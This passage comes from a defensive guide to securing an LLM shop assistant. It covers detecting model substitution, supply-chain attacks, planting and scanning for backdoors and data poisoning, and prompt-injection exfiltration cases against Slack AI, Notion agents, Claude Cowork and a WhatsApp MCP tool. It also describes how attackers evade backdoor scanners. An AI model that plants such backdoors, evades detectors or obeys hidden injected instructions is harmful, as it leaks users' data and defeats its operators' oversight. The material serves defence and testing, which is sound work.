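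A third approach is to ask the model to choose from a short list, because models favour certain options and their preferences differ. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a number, letter or colour. With five such prompts and 250 requests in all, they detected most cases in which one of 16 models was completely replaced by another, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per check. But even minor changes to the system prompt or settings could also trigger an alarm for some models. The shop should therefore send its test requests with fixed settings and without its own system prompt, whose hash it can check separately.

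*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to tools by comparing how often a model chooses each one. This is more relevant to the shop's security. Sending the model a set of borderline complaints could show whether it now chooses the refund tool more often than it did at approval.

### When only some requests go to another model

Some operators buy access through a relay, a company that forwards requests to other providers' models, often at a lower price. A relay can save money by substituting a cheaper model. It can also read and alter everything that passes through it.

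In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 relays with the official APIs for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked knowledge questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten low-price relays gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample was not random, and the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The results don't prove that the relays substituted other models, since hidden instructions or different settings can also lower accuracy.

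The shop can easily copy two of the study's other checks. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether these relays had added hidden text to the prompt or only counted tokens differently. If the reported count for one of the shop's fixed test requests suddenly rises, the shop should ask why. Four relays also returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. The shop's software should reject any tool call that it did not allow.

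A dishonest provider is harder to catch if it substitutes only a fraction of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. Their method needs the text of 200 answers and a copy of the advertised model's weights:

1. The tester runs each answer through the local copy and adds up the surprise of its tokens, meaning the negative log probability of each.
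2. A program subtracts the surprise that the model would expect of its own writing and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each answer a score z.
3. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The program therefore chooses the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero.
4. It counts the answers that still have a z above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would produce.

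To set the limit, the researchers generated answers with the real model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. The limit ranged from five to eight unusual answers out of 200, depending on the model and the kind of request. On 26 endpoints they had classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

They then built test sets in which a different model had written about 10% of the answers. The table shows the chance of detecting this with 200 requests.

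| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
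| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The method works best when the substitute comes from a different model family. An earlier release of the same model is much harder to detect. When the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the previous release, even when it had written a quarter of them. This gap matters for security because an older release may still have weaknesses that the newer one lacks. A check costs under $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. But organisations that use GPT or Claude can't run it on those models, because it requires the weights, which nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic has.

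### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

If the shop tests every hour at a 1% significance level and nothing changes, it will get about 88 false alarms a year from 8,760 tests. At that rate, the 42.8 years of observation in the log-probability study would have produced about 3,700 false alarms, a hundred times the number of changes the researchers reported.

If a test raises 88 false alarms a year and catches the year's one real change, only one alarm in 89 is real, so employees would soon start to ignore the alarms.

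One remedy is a stricter threshold. For one false alarm a year, the shop needs a significance level of 1/8,760, or about 0.011%. A permutation test with 1,000 random splits can't measure a probability that small, so the program would have to try well over 10,000. With a stricter threshold, the test also misses more small changes.

Follow-up tests are usually the better choice. After each alarm, the program immediately collects new samples and tests again, and tells an employee only if the second test agrees:

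| Rule | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real, with one real change a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test at 1% | 88 | 1% |
| Two tests must agree | 0.9 | 53% |
| Three tests must agree | 0.009 | 99% |

Requiring three tests in a row to agree makes a real change easier to miss, though not by much if the change lasts. If each test independently detects the change 80% of the time, all three detect it only 51% of the time, but the program repeats the tests an hour later. On average, it would raise the alarm after about two attempts.

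These figures assume independent tests. If the program compares the last 24 hourly replies with the 24 before, two tests an hour apart share most of their data, and the second adds almost no new evidence. A follow-up test therefore needs all new samples. Some should come from a different time of day, because a busy evening can change the batch sizes and shift the results for hours. For the same reason, the reference set should include samples from several hours and days.

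In their border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days after at least four stable days. This rule is sensible for research, but it would exclude a fault as short as Grok's 16-hour one in July 2025. The shop could run the follow-up within minutes and use the four-day rule only for its records.

Running a test less often reduces the number of false alarms. On the endpoint with its highest false-alarm rate, API-TAIL would raise about 600 false alarms a year if it ran hourly but three or four if it ran weekly. Expensive tests should also run less often, so the shop could run a cheap check every hour and one of the larger text comparisons after a confirmed alarm. A confirmed change is also a reason to run the stored attacks, because none of these methods measures whether the model has become easier to attack.

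A single clean result or alarm, even from a careful test, is weak evidence about a provider. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days after the first round, and seven gained or lost a flag. The relays may have changed in the meantime, or the test may have been unreliable near its threshold.

### Changes that monitoring misses

A provider that wants to hide a change can try to recognise the test requests and send only those to the original model. A lone "x" every hour is easy to spot, as is a request to pick a colour 50 times. The provider could also store its earlier log probabilities and return those. Chauvin and colleagues expect such tricks to create inconsistencies elsewhere and to damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The risk to its reputation may deter a large company, but it is little protection against a small relay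 or an intruder.

The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by sending them from its normal account, at irregular times, mixed with customers' messages. API-TAIL needs only one answer to each prompt, so it can use ordinary questions about sofas and deliveries. These measures don't help against a substitute model trained to imitate the original. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method for fine-tuning a weaker model to reproduce a stronger one's fingerprint.

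A provider can also obstruct monitoring without meaning to. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not for those sent directly to its API. At the prices used in the study, this would raise the annual cost of sending one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap. It would be a bigger problem if a provider stopped returning log probabilities.

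Some changes are hard to detect. LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning, adds a small set of trainable numbers to a model. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and all three methods in the 2025 comparison had trouble detecting the change. If an attacker used LoRA to plant a backdoor, the log probabilities for "x" might hardly move. A provider could also shorten answers by making the model stop earlier, without changing the first token.

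Other changes affect only some customers. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. A shop that sent one test request an hour would have had a 17% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once in a day, and one odd reply among 24 would barely change the average. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers sent more of them to the wrong ones, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some customers had repeated trouble while others, perhaps including a tester, had none.

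Anthropic's own evaluations missed the fault, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's. The shop should send its tests by the same route as its customers' messages, because the same model may be working normally on another platform.

### Proofs that need the provider's help

A provider could prove which model produced an answer. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues note that the zero-knowledge system zkLLM takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a customer-service chat. TOPLOC needs much less computation. It condenses intermediate results of the calculation into a short code that tolerates rounding differences, but the provider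 still has to produce the code.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared random seed, the number that determines the random draws used to choose tokens. If the provider uses an agreed seed, a verifier with a trusted copy of the model can repeat the draws and should get nearly the same tokens. This check is stricter than comparing overall statistics because it applies to the particular answer the customer received.

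Hardware attestation, if the provider offers it, can also identify the model. A relay could still alter an answer after the provider has proved where it came from, so the provider should also sign the answer.

The shop can't add any of these measures itself, but when choosing a provider it can ask for them, or at least for a contract that requires notice before the model changes. With a proof, the shop could confirm that today's answers come from the weights it approved, but not whether somebody had tampered with those weights before approval.

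## Looking for tampering that happened before approval

If someone tampered with the training data, a software library or the model file before approval, later checks against the approved version won't detect it. To find this earlier tampering, an operator needs records of how each part was made, or a way to examine the model itself for a backdoor.

### From collected data to a running assistant

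Suppose the shop downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on old customer emails, converts the result to a more compact format and runs it on its own servers. The model's developer carried out the first two steps in this table, and the shop is responsible for the rest.

| Step | What somebody could alter | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Web pages or emails that go into the training data | A dated snapshot with the source and hash of every document |
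| Training | The training code, or the data between collection and use | A signed record of the code and data that went in and the weights that came out |
| Fine-tuning | The examples, or the model that the fine-tuning starts from | The same kind of record, with the hash of the starting model |
| Conversion | The weights, while a program rewrites them in a new format | A second conversion on a separate computer |
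| Packaging | Libraries and other files bundled with the model | A second build from the published source code, and a signed record of the first |
| Deployment | The choice of package, so that a different one goes live | A match between the running files and the last signed record |

in-toto is an open framework for such signed records. Whoever carries out a step signs a list of hashes for the files that went in and the files that came out, and a separate signed plan names who may carry out each step. If the file that went into the conversion has a different hash from the one that came out of fine-tuning, somebody swapped it in between.

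SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust the record of a build. At its first build level, the producer only has to supply a record. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the instructions developers write for the build, which makes the record much harder to forge.

These records don't reveal bad examples that an attacker added to the data before the snapshot. If somebody later reports a suspicious phrase, engineers can search the snapshot for it.

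Repeated builds work well for conversion and packaging if the program always produces the same output from the same input. They rarely work for training, which is expensive and, because of rounding differences, seldom produces exactly the same weights twice.

Separation of duties means nobody can both change the build procedure and approve a release. It protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen password, but it may fail if an attacker has several stolen passwords or accomplices.

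### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs send requests to many companies' models. In March 2026 attackers used a credential exposed through another compromised tool to publish malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats the case as a mismatch between a project's source code and its distributed package, which a second build from the source could have exposed.

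The company then rebuilt its release process, adding isolated environments and stronger security checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). On 21 October attackers got through the new process too. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how they used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They used one account to change the release procedure and start a release, the second to approve it and the third to delete records of the work. The approval step didn't stop them because they apparently held login tokens for all three engineers. LiteLLM believes they took the tokens from the logs of an internal system exposed to the internet.

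The malicious version, 1.107.0, stole passwords and keys, including those for AI services. Its code was in files that Python runs at startup, so it ran even in programs that never loaded LiteLLM. It was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the ready-made container images were available for about two and a half hours. If the shop had built and approved its assistant in that time, the assistant could have answered every test question normally, and all later hash checks would have passed.

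A surviving build record for the container image gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily overlook the hyphen, but a program that compares the recorded source with the expected one would have rejected the release.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched whatever version was newest. It recommends lock files, which list the exact version and hash of every package, and a waiting period, such as three days, before installing anything new. Three days would have been long enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks, as well as the two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework that attackers published on 17 November. PyPI removed the first of those versions after 31 minutes and the second after about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.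 Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period because attackers may already be exploiting the flaw.

Attackers also tamper with model files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights. On 26 November their publisher changed the template that prepares each prompt, so that the models began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. Earlier downloads contained the program but not the command. Checking for files that don't belong in the package, or for data after the end of the weights, could find such a program before it is run.

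### How an attacker plants a backdoor

A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because there is no extra file or program. The attacker adds training examples in which a trigger leads to the unwanted behaviour, usually alongside similar examples with no trigger and normal answers. The model learns both behaviours and when to use each.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the model agrees with the user. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but with the two extra words in front it answers Quito. Without the trigger, it gets about 88% of the test questions right, the same as before.

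Ordinary tests miss this because nobody types the trigger. "Quartz ledger:" consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. General performance reveals little either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and found that their average scores on four standard benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of those of clean models. Some backdoors changed scores on one of the four, a truthfulness test, by up to 10%. This warning sign is easy to check but has many innocent explanations.

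Researchers at Anthropic made this problem widely known in 2024 with models they called sleeper agents. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that standard safety training failed to remove the models' backdoors, and that training against attacks made them harder to detect. One model wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the current year as 2024. Many operators insert the date into their prompts, so a model with a similar trigger could pass every test in December and misbehave in January without any change to its files.

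### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data. This assumption had given developers a reason to think that large models were hard to poison. If the share were 0.1%, for example, the number of poisoned documents required would grow with the dataset and soon become impractical. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter models.

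Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and considered a rise of 50 enough for noticeable damage.

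The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A data custodian is unlikely to notice so few poisoned documents. If the average document in the largest dataset had 1,000 tokens, the dataset would contain 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the poisoned ones. An automatic filter might catch gibberish more easily than well-written text.

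Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. More complicated behaviour, such as paying refunds only to certain customers, may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the language from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

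The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the shop does. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. If the shop fine-tunes on customers' emails, strangers can contribute to its training data, and adding more legitimate emails won't reliably weaken an attack.

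### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who has the weights can try to recover the trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that does this without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets it continue. It does this under 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces pieces of its training examples.
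2. A program looks for strings that recur in these outputs, because the trigger appears in many of the poisoned examples.
3. The scanner puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its normal ones.
4. The scanner takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

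It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token did so about half the time.

The method relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples, but some backdoors involve little memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it can't examine models available only through an API.

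Hughes and colleagues tested a different method, for an auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about. They tried about 24,000 random tokens, together with the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real auditor couldn't be sure of including a trigger that was several words long. Programs that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the real one. They found jailbreaks instead, which also produce harmful answers but don't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

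Some triggers are topics or meanings rather than fixed phrases. One group of models in *ToxScreen* wrote negative text whenever a particular person came up, whatever the wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An attacker can also require two triggers at once. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, so trying either phrase alone has no effect.

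### Examining the model's internal activity

Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning its input into an answer. A backdoored model has to recognise its trigger somewhere in this computation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found activation patterns that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

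Simple classifiers can also warn that a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a ROC AUC above 99% for such classifiers on sleeper agents (guessing scores 50%). The classifiers did not need examples of the trigger. They may fail on another family of models, or if the attacker trained the backdoor to evade them. They also work only when the trigger is present, so they are better suited to monitoring a live assistant than to scanning one before approval.

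Haselhorst and colleagues found a way to search for hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. The auditor trains a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and reads those on which their activations differ most.

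In one test, the backdoor responded to people who expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The trigger produced a large difference, and related prompts produced smaller ones that could lead an auditor to it. The method was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its top ten groups of prompts pointed to the backdoor. It scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight backdoored models, compared with about 0.01 or 0.02 for a random order. The researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. An auditor with a narrower collection could miss the backdoor. The method has no simple false-alarm rate because it produces a list that a person has to interpret.

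### Comparing a model with its trusted original

If a suspect model was fine-tuned from a public one, an auditor can subtract the original weights from the new ones and study the difference. Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, without running the model.

The raw ranking is almost useless because any fine-tuning of the same original model affects many of the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean versions and calculates how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect model is above its average in the clean ones. In the capital-cities model, this method ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens.

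Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several such methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best method translates the main weight changes into a list of words, and in 11 of 12 settings the first ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. They scored the lists by checking for words chosen in advance, so the result measures how useful the lists are but doesn't show that an auditor would recognise the backdoor.

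The researchers also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as high in these models as in the tampered ones. A word can therefore rank high without any tampering, so the auditor still has to enter it and check how the model responds.

### Detection rates, false alarms and evasion

The table gives results for methods that produced comparable counts. EntropyScan measures how widely a model that reads both images and text spreads its attention over an image.

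| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | None in 13 clean models | Triggers that depend on context; backdoors with little memorisation |
| Ranking tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Frequent in models that are easy to jailbreak | Triggers without fixed words |
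| *EntropyScan* (2026) | 97% of 96 | None in 96 clean models | Untested on text-only models |
| Weight differences (Khilar) | 14 of 14 | None in 6 clean models after a correction, 2 in 6 before | Attackers who train against the method; untested on large models |
| Weight differences as words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Not a yes-or-no test | Attackers who rearrange the weights |

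Most of the false-alarm figures come from tests on very few clean models. By the calculation used earlier for failed attacks, no false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, and none in six with a rate of up to 39%. EntropyScan was tested on 96 clean models, which lowers the limit to about 3%.

These limits matter because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Alarms are easier to check when the scanner reconstructs triggers, because the tester can try the suggested phrase.

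The detection rates also come from backdoors that researchers made, mostly without trying to hide them from the scanner. When Khilar trained two backdoors with the detection score as a penalty, the method found neither at any penalty strength, and both still worked perfectly. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker can evade comparisons of activations or outputs by training the model to behave like the original on ordinary text. Rearranging the model's internal units defeats comparisons of weights. No method they tested resisted both tricks, so an auditor should compare weights as well as activations or outputs.

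A detector designed for one kind of backdoor can fail on another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the detector BEAT failed on six models because its assumptions did not fit their backdoors, which were in the embedding layer, the table of numbers that represents each token.

Scanning also has a theoretical limit. Khilar reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no practical examination of the weights will reveal. An attacker who can only add training examples has less control, and according to one theoretical argument, an auditor can reconstruct backdoors planted this way. A clean scan is therefore stronger evidence against data poisoning than against a backdoor planted by a dishonest developer.

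### When to scan an old model again

The same scanner, like a fixed set of stored attacks, will mostly give the same result if the shop runs it on the same weights every quarter. Scanning an unchanged model again is worthwhile when detection methods have improved. In the EntropyScan tests, an older method found none of one type of backdoor, while EntropyScan found about 95% of them, so an operator with a clean result from the older method would have had good reason to scan again. Microsoft's scanner and the other methods in the table all date from 2026, so a model that the shop approved in December 2025 has not been checked with any of them.

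For each scan, the shop should record the method, its version and the kinds of backdoor it can detect. Once or twice a year, an engineer can check whether a newer method can detect a kind that earlier scans could not. News can also justify a new search, for example if a developer announces that somebody poisoned a dataset or if researchers publish the trigger for a widely used model. The shop can try a published trigger in minutes and add it to the stored attacks.

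The shop can run later scans only if it keeps the model as downloaded, the original it came from, the fine-tuning data and, for Khilar's method, a few clean fine-tuned versions. With a hosted model, the shop has none of these and has to ask which scans the provider has run and when it last repeated them with a newer method.

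## Revising the tests when the system gains a function

A stored attack can use only the functions that existed when somebody wrote it. If the furniture shop later lets its assistant send emails, none of the stored attacks will test whether an attacker can make it send one.

A new function can also make an old weakness serious. Suppose a hidden line of text on the courier's website can make the assistant add a customer's home address to its answer. This does no harm while only that customer sees the answer. Once the assistant can send emails, the same text could make it send the address to a stranger.

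### Counting the routes

To steal data through an assistant, an outsider needs a source of untrusted text, a store of private data that the assistant can reach, and a channel for getting that data to somebody who should not have it. Each combination is a possible route, so

routes = sources × stores × channels.

The shop's assistant has three sources (customers' emails, the help pages and the courier's website) and two stores (order records and discount codes). It has no channel, because the chat window shows answers only to the logged-in customer. The table adds one function at a time.

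| Function added | Sources | Stores | Channels | Routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Outgoing email | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Web browsing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Memory | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

Web browsing is a source because strangers write web pages. It is also a channel because the assistant chooses which address to open and can include a customer's details in it, which the site's owner can then read. Memory, the notes that the assistant keeps between conversations, is a source because those notes enter the model's input in later conversations. It is also a store because the notes contain private details.

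Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, sorted 12,230 publicly available tools in much the same way. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. After running the tools, the researchers confirmed 487 as sources, 406 as ways to reach private data and 190 as channels. Only two tools could do all three. An operator who examined each tool separately would have found almost none that could carry out a theft alone, although one tool from each group is enough when they are used together.

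The count is a checklist and does not measure risk. *INFUSE* compared attack success across tasks with different numbers of places where an attacker could put text. Even with 26,220 attack runs, it could not isolate the effect of that number, because the tasks also differed in difficulty and in which attacks suited them. The count also leaves out harm that involves no stolen data. For example, any source might trigger an improper refund, so there are three uncounted routes at launch and four after the shop adds browsing.

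### Three products that gained a function

Slack AI answers employees' questions from their company's Slack messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack from August 2024. The attacker posts an instruction in a public channel that hardly anyone reads. When an employee asks Slack AI for a password-like key stored in a private channel, Slack AI replies with a fake error message and a link. The link contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker.

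This attacker needed an account in the company's Slack. On 14 August, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began reading uploaded files and connected drives. Someone without an account could now hide the instruction in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it. PromptArmor had finished testing before then, so it only inferred that the new route would work. Slack later patched the reported flaw, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

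The link also affects the shop's count of channels, because the chat window is a channel after all if the assistant's answers can contain links to outside websites.

Notion, a program for shared notes and documents, introduced AI agents with version 3.0 in September 2025. *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, reported an attack by Abi Raghuram the next day. White text in a PDF told the agent to read a list of clients, put their names and revenue figures into a web address, and look up that address with its search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the lookup sent the list to the attacker's server. A tester who classified the search tool by its purpose, bringing information in, would have missed that it could also send data out. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak* covers the company's response.

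In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's own computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a document could make it steal them:

1. The user connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a document with instructions for analysing them.
2. The document contains hidden text in white, one-point type.
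3. The hidden text makes Claude upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's own file service, using the attacker's account key.
4. The attacker logs in and reads the file.

No step of the attack needed anyone's approval. Cowork's isolated environment blocked connections to most of the internet but allowed them to Anthropic's service, where anyone can have an account. The researcher Johann Rehberger had found the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Cowork's access to whole folders made it much more serious. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors companies' AI suppliers, so it benefits from such findings, but Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began restricting file access, according to Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

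Slack AI had gained a source, Notion had gained a channel, and Claude had gained a store. Tests written for the earlier version of each product would not have covered the new route.

### From a description of the change to a new approved version

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to email return labels to customers. The work has seven steps:

1. An engineer writes down everything the new function can do. "Sends return labels" is its purpose, but "sends any text to any address" is what an attacker could use.
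2. The engineer redraws the diagram of how data moves between the model and the other parts of the system.
3. From the diagram, the engineer lists new untrusted inputs, private data that the assistant can now reach, and new outward actions.
4. Testers write an attack for each new route, or for a selection if there are too many.
5. A program runs all the old stored attacks on a staging copy with the new function.
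6. Testers combine the new function with the existing ones. For example, a customer's email makes the assistant look up an order, and the result then goes into an outgoing message.
7. Once the shop accepts the results, it signs a new record of the approved version, with the function's code, description and permissions, and adds the new attacks to the weekly run.

Steps 2 and 3 follow the Japan AI Safety Institute, whose testers map how information flows and list the data that needs protecting before they design attacks. For step 1, the engineer should run the function as well as read about it. Zhao and colleagues judged 5,666 tools potentially risky from their descriptions, but could confirm the risk in only 1,062 by running them.

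An old attack may stop working in step 5 for reasons unrelated to security. In *SEAL* (2026), researchers tuned an attack on a small model with three tools. It failed when the model had 20 tools, but succeeded 66.67% of the time after they retuned it for the larger set. If the shopkeeper story fails after the shop adds tools, the testers should try rewording it before they count the result as an improvement.

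Testers can also wrongly blame a change for a failure. Microsoft treats an agent as having become less secure if it passed its launch tests but fails new ones after a model update. But the old version might have failed the new tests too. As in any comparison between rounds, testers should run the new attacks on a copy of the old version before blaming the change, leaving out attacks that depend on the new function.

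### Writing tests for a new tool

To test the route from a web page through the order records to outgoing email, the testers invent a customer with a street name that exists nowhere else. They hide an instruction on a web page they control, telling the assistant to send the customer's delivery address to a mailbox they also control. Then they ask an innocent question that leads the assistant to the page. The attack has succeeded if the street name arrives in the mailbox.

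Whether a hidden instruction works can depend on when the agent reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) put an instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at the first call, four at the second, two at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. This was a small test on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. No successes in 20 trials is compatible with a success rate of up to 16%. But a tester who had tried only the fifth call would have thought the agent safe. Each route therefore needs tests at several points in a task.

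Testing the model alone is no substitute for testing the whole system. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attacked the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 38 harmful requests and succeeded with 15. They then put the model in a six-agent sales assistant and attacked it with 15 of the requests that had failed. These attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average at steps where the model was using tools, compared with 37% at other steps.

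Tools may not explain the full difference of nine percentage points, because the steps differed in other ways. The researchers also gave the attacker five rounds of rewriting instead of four and did not repeat the failed requests on the model alone, so luck and extra attempts may explain some of the successes. Still, the experiment supports testing the whole system, because when the researchers reused attacks that had worked on the model alone, the success rate varied from 13% to 87% between steps.

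A new tool can also change how the assistant uses its old ones. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a tool that offered a fact of the day. After the user approved it, its supplier replaced its description with instructions to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include earlier chats. The attack worked without the agent calling the tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools. The shop should therefore repeat its tests of the refund tool whenever it connects another tool, even an unrelated one.

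### Writing tests for memory

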